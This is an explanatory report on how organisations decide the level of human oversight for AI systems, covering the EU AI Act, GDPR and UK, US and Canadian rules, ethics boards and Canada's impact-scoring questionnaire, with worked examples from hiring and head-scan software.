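# How organisations set the level of human oversight for AI systems: law, technical complexity and ethics boards

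## What human oversight of an AI system is and who decides how much there is

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people monitor the system and intervene to prevent or reduce harm from its use. Any organisation that uses AI has to decide how much oversight to provide. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes, for example, a system that a company uses to screen job applicants. Applicants record videos of themselves answering interview questions. One software module turns the speech into text, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, gives each person a suitability score from 0 to 100 per cent. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to interview in person. Poor sound is known to cause errors in the transcript, especially for people whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower a good applicant's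 score.

Suppose 2,000 people apply and the system marks 1,700 as unsuitable. The company could have a recruiter check every rejection, which would take about 142 hours at five minutes a recording. Checking a random sample of one in twenty would take about seven hours and give a rough idea of how often the system goes wrong, but most of the people it wrongly turned down would stay rejected. The company could also monitor only overall figures, such as the average scores of native and non-native speakers. This can reveal a pattern that nobody would notice file by file, but it doesn't help any particular applicant. The company must also decide whether to hold rejection letters until the check is done, and whether the recruiter can reverse a rejection herself or has to persuade a manager first.

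The level of oversight means how many outputs a person checks, whether the person checks them before or after they take effect, and how much time and authority the person has to do so. The person who checks the outputs is the reviewer. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change what the system recommended.

### Monitoring, intervening and the layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues propose defining oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce, to a sufficient degree, the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields. Because the activity must be deliberate, a clerk who happens to spot an odd score is not overseeing the system. The organisation must have given someone that duty, trained them for it and organised work so that they can do it.

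The duty has two parts, monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means observing the system's behaviour and outputs and comparing them with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervening means acting on what monitoring finds by correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case to someone more senior, or having developers retrain the system. Each is of little use without the other, since a reviewer can protect people only by both noticing the garbled transcript and having the power to change the score.

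Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they describe more and less ambitious versions of it. In the least ambitious, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. A harder version requires the person to pick out the wrong outputs and override only those. The most demanding version aims for the person and the system to do better together than either would alone. An organisation that has not chosen among these versions will struggle to say how much checking is enough.

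Much oversight goes beyond checking individual outputs. The same authors separate real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, using the example of a hospital where AI software analyses CT head scans for bleeding in the brain, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist who reads the scan and signs the report provides real-time oversight. She can correct or ignore the software's output before it affects that patient's treatment. Systemic oversight covers many patients over days or weeks. Senior radiologists, clinical safety staff and the system's designers search the records for recurring errors, worse results in some patient groups and drift, a change over time in how well a model performs. They can order retraining, or restrict or suspend the software. In compliance oversight, compliance officers and, outside the hospital, regulators enforce medical-device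 law, professional standards and contracts. Regulators can withdraw the system's certification.

A fault that is obvious at one layer can be invisible at another. Suppose the hospital replaces a scanner and the software begins to miss slightly more small bleeds. Each radiologist sees one or two misses and attributes them to chance, so the change shows up only when someone counts them all. A single false alarm is not noticeable in the monthly figures, but it matters a good deal to the patient who is about to have an unnecessary procedure. An organisation therefore has to set a level of oversight at each layer, because heavy checking at one does not make up for none at another.

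### In, on and over the loop

Organisations often describe their arrangements as "human in the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. For the hiring company, these would roughly mean approving every rejection, monitoring rejections with the power to stop one, and reviewing monthly totals.

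Usage varies, though. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reserves "on the loop" for the supervision of low-risk systems and uses "human in command" for people who hold ultimate authority over a system. Part of the confusion is historical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to separate fields that meant different things by it. In aviation, the human was a user who had to prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, someone who authorised consequential actions; and in machine learning, a source of feedback for further training. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go back to an early engineering diagram of remotely supervised machines, where information travelled in an actual loop from sensors to a controller and instructions travelled back. They argue that a decision about a job applicant has no such return path, and that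 "human in the loop" hides what the person actually does. They use "humanwashing" to mean language that puts a system in the best possible light without disclosing its downsides.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to clarify the terms by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. A person is in the loop, like a gate, if there would be no decision without her. She is on the loop, like a switch, if the decision would go ahead anyway but she could stop or change it. For example, a recruiter is in the loop if a hiring system sends a rejection only after she approves it, and on the loop if the system sends it unless she vetoes it within an hour. A person on the loop can act in real time, afterwards, as in a weekly audit that changes how the system treats later cases, or in advance, by setting limits on what the system may do. Baum and Laux give the example of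 a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency. Nobody could correct the car in the moment, but a person can adjust the distance at which the brakes engage.

Even this clearer distinction does not determine how much checking takes place. A recruiter who must click "approve" on every rejection is in the loop whether she listens to each recording or clears 300 files an hour. Baum and Laux would not count her as an overseer in the second case, because they say oversight requires a person who is prepared and able to intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their view and holds that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight. A colleague on the loop who studies twenty doubtful cases a day may protect applicants better than a recruiter who clears 300 files an hour.

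Nominal review is review that appears in the records but had no real chance of changing the outcome. Review becomes nominal when the reviewer has too little time or lacks the authority to override the system. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a separate problem because it can affect a reviewer who has enough of both. Gaube and colleagues describe cases in which a radiologist may look less closely at a scan that the software did not flag, and a person with diabetes may trust an automated insulin pump over their own physical symptoms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the provision on human oversight, explicitly mentions automation bias.

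### Law, technical complexity and ethics review

Formally, the managers of the organisation that uses the system, which EU law calls the deployer, decide the level of oversight, but others limit their choice. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, decides what a reviewer can see on the screen and which controls she has. A team leader who sets an hourly target for files determines how long each check can take, regardless of the written policy. Apart from these practical limits, the main influences on the managers' decision are law, technical complexity and ethics review.

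For some uses of AI, the law sets a minimum level of human oversight by requiring that people be able to oversee the system or take a real part in the decision. Organisations can usually choose how much oversight to add beyond that minimum.

Technical complexity affects what a reviewer can detect. The term covers the features that make a system hard to check: opacity, many interacting parts, change over time, speed and autonomy. The hiring system has several of these. It gives a score without reasons. Its two modules interact, so a mistake in the transcript turns up as a low rating, and a recruiter who sees only the rating cannot trace the mistake. In the version that Gaube and colleagues describe, the hiring manager has a warning tool that monitors sound quality and transcription errors. The system's accuracy may also change as the pool of applicants changes. Speed and autonomy matter most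 with AI agents, which carry out a task through many actions of their own rather than a single output. An agent may have taken dozens of steps by the time a person looks at the result. Complexity makes it hard to set a level of oversight because it strengthens the case for checking while making each check less likely to catch an error. Adding reviewers may not solve this problem, and the organisation may need to give them better tools, put tighter limits on the system or use a simpler one.

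An ethics board judges whether the use is acceptable and on what conditions. The hiring company's board might allow managers to use the scores to invite people but not to reject them, or might rule that people whose recordings fall below a certain sound quality should not be scored. Neither condition follows from the legal minimum or from a technical assessment. The company may also have good reason not to go ahead with a use that is lawful and easy to check.

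### What an ethics board is

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, define an ethics board broadly, as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". The boards that matter for human oversight are a narrower group of standing bodies, internal or appointed by the organisation, that review AI projects for ethical acceptability. They go by many names. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science. They use the term "algorithm review boards", although none of the boards they heard about had that name. Members included privacy officers, clinicians, biostatisticians and people with legal expertise. Some boards could stop a project or approve it with conditions, and others could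 only advise.

IBM (2024) describes the AI Ethics Board that it formed in 2019. Designated staff in each business unit review proposed uses first and forward some of them to the board. The assessment covers the type of data, where the technology will be used and by whom, and whether someone could put it to a harmful secondary use. It ends with "guardrails" for the project. These can include rules about human review, through which a board affects the level of oversight.

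A legal or compliance team works out what statutes, regulators and contracts require and whether the organisation meets those requirements, whereas an ethics board can object to a use that is legal. In practice the two are closely linked. IBM's board belongs to a wider governance programme that the company built from its privacy programme, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board might assess compliance with regulations as part of a review that internal auditors usually carry out.

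Outside peer reviewers are specialists who do not answer to the organisation. They judge whether a piece of work is technically sound, and their task ends once they have reported on it. An ethics board is a continuing body that reviews successive projects from the same organisation. Some or all of its members may come from outside, and Schuett and colleagues consider boards that are separate legal entities under contract to the company. A board can also commission an outside audit, for instance when its members lack the expertise.

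Research ethics committees, which American universities call institutional review boards, have a narrower remit in another way, because their job is to protect the people who take part in research. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes them as focused on direct effects on those people and less concerned with what others later do with the results. Under US federal rules, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. *ESR* (2021), a paper on an ethics and society review for AI research, concludes that most AI research falls outside their purview. Such a committee could approve a trial of the head-scan software without considering how many scans a radiologist should re-read once the hospital has bought it. One limitation that people mentioned to Hadley and colleagues is that these committees are not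 designed for the long-term monitoring that a system in use requires. Names are a poor guide here too, since Schuett and colleagues count DeepMind's "Institutional Review Committee" among the ethics boards of AI companies.

### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on how organisations set the level of oversight, and on whether the oversight works, varies widely in kind. Statutes and regulators' guidance set out what an organisation must do, which may differ considerably from what it does. Scoring methods grade a system on its features and use the grade to determine which safeguards are required. They make the reasoning explicit, but the quality of a grade depends on the questions and weights behind it. Theoretical work describes what a reviewer would need in order to reduce harm, but not how often reviewers have it.

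Experiments can isolate the effect of a single change, such as whether people see the AI's recommendation before or after they decide for themselves, though they often use volunteers and an artificial task. Studies of systems in use involve real stakes but seldom offer a clean comparison, because it is hard to know what the same staff would have decided without the system. Interviews and internal documents can show how boards and governance staff work, but organisations choose much of what becomes public. Inquiries into failures reconstruct events in more detail than any other source, but they are ordered only when a case has gone badly enough.

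## What laws require and what they leave to the organisation

The European Union's AI Act goes further than most laws in describing what human oversight should make possible, but it requires oversight only for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, so the rules probably also cover software that scores applicants' video interviews. Software that looks for bleeding in head scans would probably be covered as a medical device.

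### Article 14: what a reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 contains the main rule on oversight and mostly addresses the provider. Under the European Commission's online text, current to 27 July 2026, the provider must design a high-risk system, with a suitable interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. In the hiring case, such misuse could include a manager sorting the list by score and never opening a recording.

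Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a system that assesses recorded job interviews might build in a warning about poor sound and instruct the hiring company to have someone listen to every flagged recording before sending a rejection. A riskier or more autonomous system needs more oversight, but Article 14 has no scale for deciding how much more, such as what share of files to check. Canada's federal government, by contrast, grades its automated decision systems from I to IV and attaches safeguards to each grade.

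The article then lists five things that the provider must enable the people assigned to oversight to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

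A recruiter would therefore need to know that a bad microphone can lower a score, and would need a control that puts a rejected applicant back on the list. The provider must provide this information and control only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it has some room to argue that a particular measure doesn't suit its product.

All five items on the list are abilities, so a recruiter who could reverse any score but never opens a file has all of them. The opening paragraph of Article 14 suggests that having these abilities is not enough, because it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, treat effectiveness as the standard for judging whether a provider has complied. Even on that reading, Article 14 does not specify the level of oversight.

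Article 14 sets a minimum number of human reviewers only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the second check where a mistake would be most serious.

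### Article 26: who does the checking

Under Article 26, the deployer's main oversight duty is to assign the task to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A recruiter who needs her manager's agreement to reverse a rejection arguably lacks the authority. The article does not list time as a requirement, although a regulator could treat it as a form of support.

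Beyond this, the deployer's freedom depends on the provider. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, but Article 26 lets it organise its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the instructions for the hiring system call for a person to check every rejection, the company can't check only one in twenty. If they call only for regular review by trained staff, the company can choose between seven hours of checking and 142. A provider may have a commercial reason to keep its instructions loose, since a product that requires 142 hours of listening is harder to sell.

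Several other duties in Article 26 bear on oversight across many cases. Deployers must monitor how the system operates and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell workers when they introduce such a system at the workplace, and tell people when a system in a listed use makes or assists decisions about them. Even where the two-person check does not apply, police who use biometric identification on recorded material may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

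The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened a separate duty on training. Article 4 of the Act used to require all providers and deployers, whatever the risk of their systems, to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee any individual a specific level. Article 26 still sets a stricter requirement for competent and trained reviewers, but only for high-risk systems.

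### Whether adding a person takes a system out of the high-risk class

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an organisation cannot avoid these duties by having a person approve each output. A system is high-risk because of its intended purpose, which a human reviewer does not change. Once a system is classified as high-risk, the law requires human oversight of it.

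However, under Article 6(3), a system in a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To use this exemption, which can depend on human involvement, the provider has to show that the system does at least one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task; improves the result of a completed human activity; detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless there is proper human review; or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

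The European Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is a narrow procedural task, but scoring or ranking them is not. A tool that gives an official references to relevant law may count as preparatory, while one that recommends a result in a particular case does not. The third condition comes closest to a rule about the level of oversight. The Commission says that "proper" review must be meaningful and comprehensive, so the reviewer must consider the original evidence together with whatever the system has flagged. The system must also explain any discrepancy it flags.

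The hiring system would count as high-risk on almost any reading, because it scores people, and an automated evaluation of someone's likely performance at work is profiling. The Commission treats modules that jointly influence a decision as one system, including the linked actions of AI agents. A transcription module that feeds a suitability score is therefore part of a high-risk system, even though its provider might argue that the module alone only turns speech into text.

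The exemption still depends on the provider's own judgement. The provider documents its assessment before it puts the system on the market, registers the system in an EU database and hands over the assessment if a national authority asks. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission had proposed to drop the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form. Laux and Ruschemeier object that no authority reviews the provider's claim in advance, even though a system that only supports a human decision may still shape that decision because people over-rely on its suggestions. Article 14's provision on automation bias doesn't cover exempt systems, because it applies only to high-risk ones. They suggest that providers should have to address automation bias in the self-assessment. The draft guidelines define proper review, which meets part of their objection,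 but don't add a check by anyone outside the company.

Article 6 of the AI Act required the European Commission to provide the guidelines by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, and its AI Act Service Desk set 23 July as the closing date for consultation before formal adoption. Until then, providers can use the draft as a guide to the Commission's thinking, but some of the wording will probably change before the final version is adopted.

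### The new dates and the systems already on the market

Articles 6, 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone in practice. They were due to apply to the listed uses, including the hiring company's, from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including the hospital's. The stated reasons for the delay are the late arrival of technical standards and of national authorities.

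A provider that follows an officially published standard is presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. Standards are also the obvious place to explain what "commensurate" oversight involves. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development, so a provider designing an oversight interface today has only the general wording of Article 14 as a guide.

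The amendments also move AI in machinery mainly under the EU's machinery regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit the application of specific articles, including Article 14, where sector law already gives equal or better protection. Part of the hospital's oversight duty may therefore eventually come from medical-device law.

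The most contested provision concerns systems that are on the market before the new dates. Under the amended Article 111(2), as *AI Act Documents* reproduces it, the Act applies to their operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. Because the exemption applies by type and model, a vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

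Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, gathered objections to this provision while the law was still under negotiation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called it a loophole and argued that it rewards companies for launching their riskiest systems early, because those carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said hiring software, for example, might stay outside the Act indefinitely. The official reason is that providers need time and clear rules for products they have already launched. Other critics think the amendments did too little for business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, for example, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic.

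The exemption's effect will depend on what counts as a significant change in design. Software that a vendor never changes could remain exempt for years. A hiring model that the vendor rebuilds every few months to keep up with new kinds of applicants is much more likely to lose the exemption, though whether ordinary retraining counts as a significant change is open to dispute. Lagodinsky's argument about incentives holds in both cases, because a vendor benefits from launching before the deadline even if the system later loses its exemption.

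### Data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

A company that uses an exempt system must still comply with data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job application can be such a decision. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

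The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR is hard to interpret. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered it in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose automated scores lenders use when deciding on loans. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the test is whether the final decision was decisively based on the score. If so, Article 22 can apply even though a person at the bank had the formal and practical power to decide otherwise. The court looked at the whole process of granting a loan and gave little weight to a person's nominal responsibility at the end of it.

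The hiring company therefore has to do more than let managers override the scores. If managers follow the ranking almost every time, an applicant could argue that the decision was automated. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy the AI Act's rules on automation bias and staffing and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. They also point out that the law does not specify how much human involvement is enough, and that an outsider can hardly ever prove whether a person really made the decision.

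The AI Act and the GDPR therefore give organisations different reasons to add a reviewer. Adding one does not take a system out of the Act's high-risk class, but Article 22 of the GDPR does not restrict a decision if a reviewer takes a real part in it. This gives companies a strong incentive to put someone at the end of the process, and those that want the legal benefit at the lowest cost will be tempted to make the review nominal. The SCHUFA ruling makes a nominal review riskier, because a court can look at how staff use the score in practice.

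### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated unless it had "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The more a hiring decision rests on an automated suitability score, the clearer the human contribution would need to be.

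The new articles are more permissive about decisions in which nobody is meaningfully involved. Article 22B keeps tight limits on significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. An organisation may fully automate other significant decisions if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, and enable them to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The hiring company could then let the system reject UK applicants automatically and have a recruiter review only the cases of applicants who complain. That may be less work than reviewing the one-in-twenty sample, but it would leave out people who don't know that a poor recording lowered their score.

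Article 22D allows ministers to specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. In the meantime, the detail comes from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which issued draft guidance in March 2026. Under its earlier guidance on AI and data protection, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation against other factors, should not apply it routinely, and should have the authority and competence to override it. Neither the statute nor that earlier guidance sets a minimum time per case or an expected rate of overrides, so an organisation has to decide for itself what evidence would convince the regulator that its reviewers are meaningfully involved.

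### California, Colorado and US federal agencies

The United States has no general federal statute on human oversight of AI, and state rules differ on the stage at which a human reviews a decision. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology that apply to businesses from January 2027. They cover significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care, when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

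A business whose reviewers meet all three conditions is exempt from these rules. Otherwise, it must notify people before it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person who can overturn the result. California defines a qualifying reviewer more exactly than the GDPR does, but it creates a similar incentive. The hiring company could avoid these duties by declaring that its recruiters analyse every file, although a target of 300 files an hour would make that claim hard to believe.

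Colorado passed a broad AI statute, SB 24-205, in 2024 but has since repealed it and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. The 2024 statute required organisations that used AI in important decisions about people to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments. They also had to let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. As with the UK's safeguards, a person would review a decision only after it was made and only if someone objected. The statute did not specify how much time or training the reviewer should have. Companies that planned their appeals around the 2024 statute now have to check those plans against SB 26-189.

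Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, applies to federal agencies. It treats AI as high-impact when the output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them, and give those affected a way to appeal where appropriate. Human oversight must be suitable for the particular use, with a fail-safe where practicable. The word "suitable" gives agencies about as much discretion as "commensurate" gives European providers. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive one of these requirements for a particular system after making a written determination.

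### Where ethics boards fit

The European, British and Californian provisions do not require an ethics board. They place duties on providers, deployers and businesses, and the only people they mention are individual reviewers. Colorado's 2024 statute required a risk-management programme but not a board. The White House memorandum comes closest by requiring the larger agencies to convene an AI governance board of senior officials. That board coordinates the agency's use of AI and helps remove obstacles to it, which is a different task from judging whether a use is ethically acceptable.

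An organisation that sets up an ethics board therefore does so by choice, and decides how much force the board's decisions have. A board can still help apply the law, because words such as "commensurate", "appropriate" and "meaningful" require a judgement about how much harm to applicants or patients is tolerable and how much effort to spend preventing it. Without a board, that judgement is likely to fall to whoever writes the compliance file or sets the hourly target.

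### The automation-bias clause and the problem of proof

The clause on automation bias shows how hard it is to turn a psychological finding into a legal duty. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose only this one. Reviewers can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, where they trust an algorithm less than a human even after seeing that it is more accurate. A provider worried about the clause might design its system to make reviewers doubt its output, and they might then overturn correct results. In the hospital, that could mean more unnecessary procedures.

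Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the clause places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of two. The provider, which controls the interface and the instructions, must enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. But tiredness, workload, training and the reviewer's accountability for results also affect the bias, and these depend largely on the deployer. A provider could put a warning on the screen and consider its duty done, while the company using the system for hiring gave each recruiter several hundred files a day. They argue that the deployer shares the duty, because Article 26 requires competent and well-supported reviewers and should be read together with Article 14. They call this interpretation plausible, but no court has tested it yet, because neither article applies before December 2027.

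Awareness may also be the wrong target. A lighter workload can reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it, and a recruiter who understands the bias may still stop paying attention late in the day. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty could cover other biases and change with the evidence. The proposal is sensible, but it depends on standards that are late and on research that Laux and Ruschemeier describe as uncertain about causes and remedies.

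Enforcement is harder because a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, since a careful reviewer can also make a mistake. Psychologists usually detect the bias through experiments with many decisions, and recreating a company's review process as an experiment afterwards would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions in which reviewers worked, including the information they received and the time stamps on their decisions. The AI Act's record-keeping and logging duties could be more useful here than the clause itself.

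Even an expert with complete records may not know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider sets its own fairness threshold, requiring the selection rate for a minority group to be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is below the threshold. The reviewer may still judge the selection fair, given the small numbers and what she knows about the candidates. EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's figure. It is difficult to tell from the result whether she has exercised judgement or simply deferred to the machine.

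The law can require that a reviewer be competent and have the power to override the system, and that the company keep a log. However precisely lawmakers draft these requirements, they cannot establish whether the reviewer would notice an error. The log may show that a recruiter opened a file, spent eleven seconds on it and approved the rejection, but not whether she would have noticed a garbled transcript. To find that out, someone has to give her garbled transcripts and count how many she catches.

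## Scoring methods that turn risk and technical complexity into a level of oversight

The AI Act requires oversight to be "commensurate" with risk, but an organisation has to work out how many files people should review. Data protection authorities give similar advice. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026), automated decision-making needs more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight when the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, while lighter approaches may be enough elsewhere. To set the level with a scoring method, an organisation answers fixed questions about a system, adds up the points and looks up which safeguards the total requires. Canada's federal government has required its departments to do this since 2020.

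### How Canada's questionnaire produces an impact level

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. It concerns about 97 federal institutions, according to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, and it covers software that uses simple rules rather than AI if those rules replace or assist human judgement. The guide's examples include tools that screen résumés or assess skills to choose candidates for interview. Suppose a federal department buys the video-interview system to recruit public servants.

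The department has to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire, at the start of the design phase and again just before the system goes into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points in all. The points scored add up to the raw impact score. The questions cover the data (up to 55 points), the impact on people (52), the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

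A further 41 questions cover mitigation, such as consulting experts, testing data for bias, keeping an audit trail and protecting privacy. These were worth up to 75 points in the October 2025 version and are worth up to 77 in the May 2026 version. The department deducts 15 per cent from the raw score only if it earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points. It then divides the score, after any deduction, by 169, and the resulting percentage determines the impact level, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact).

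### What each level requires

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The table below combines the score ranges with the duties in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft that preceded the amendment. The adopted directive numbers its clauses differently, so details of training and approval may also have changed.

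| Level | Score | Human involvement | Outside experts | Training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system may decide alone; people check its quality and can override it | None | General, suited to each role | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | As for level I | At least one | As for level I | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | At least one | Recurring, with technical content | Deputy head |
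| IV | 76–100% | As for level III | At least two | As for level III | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is the senior official in charge of the programme, the deputy head runs the whole department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. The main dividing line for human oversight is between levels II and III, as it was in the superseded 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which also required a human to make the final decision only at levels III and IV.

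At levels III and IV, the 2024 draft would require people to review the system's output for "accuracy and appropriateness". The 2023 text required only that a person intervene at certain points and make the final decision. The draft also added a requirement that departments document every override, along with complaints and unexpected effects, and use the records to find and correct problems. Neither text sets a minimum time per case, so a manager who approves 300 rejections an hour could meet the rule on final decisions, though she could hardly claim to have reviewed each one for accuracy.

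### How mitigation points can remove the human decision

Suppose the department's answers about the hiring system add up to 90 points, 11 of them from the algorithm questions. Ninety is 53 per cent of 169, which puts the system at level III. If the system marks 1,700 applicants as unsuitable, a person has to make the final decision on each of them.

Now suppose the department has also earned 62 mitigation points. That is just over 80 per cent of 77, so the department deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. The result is 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, and the system falls to level II. The system may now reject applicants on its own. Staff need less technical training, and an assistant deputy minister, rather than the deputy head, can approve the system. With 61 mitigation points, the department would have earned no deduction and all the level III duties would have remained.

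This can happen to any system with a raw score between about 87 and 99. Departments would have little reason to do more than the minimum if they weren't rewarded for reducing risk, but the reward here removes a safeguard that the other measures may not replace. Consulting experts and carrying out a privacy assessment are worthwhile, but neither would help an applicant whose poor microphone lowered her score. A department could also start at level III, complete its consultations and paperwork during development, and come out at level II in the second assessment without having changed the model.

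The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat points out, however, that carrying out the duties attached to a level does not lower the level. Only a new assessment with updated information can change it. A department therefore can't appoint reviewers because its system is at level III and then argue that their presence makes it level II, unless what it has done earns enough credit on the mitigation questions.

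### How little the technical questions count

The algorithm questions cover whether the system can explain its outputs, whether it learns and changes in use, and how it uses protected characteristics such as race or sex. They are worth 15 of the 169 points, or about 9 per cent. Even a system that scored the maximum on the algorithm and system sections and zero elsewhere would have 32 points and stay at level I. Some kinds of complexity may also add points in other sections, such as the use of unstructured data like video.

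The low weight is defensible for the final decision. A simple rule that wrongly cuts off a benefit does as much harm as an opaque model that makes the same mistake, so possible harm to people should count for more than the technique. The weight is harder to defend if the level of oversight is also supposed to reflect how difficult the system is to check.

Complexity can still decide the outcome near the boundary between two levels. Without its 11 algorithm points, the hiring system would have 79 points, or 47 per cent, and would be at level II before any deduction. Unknown answers can therefore affect the level too, because a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk.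 A vendor that refuses to explain how its model works could leave the department with several unknown answers, a lower score and fewer duties, although a reviewer would find that system especially hard to check.

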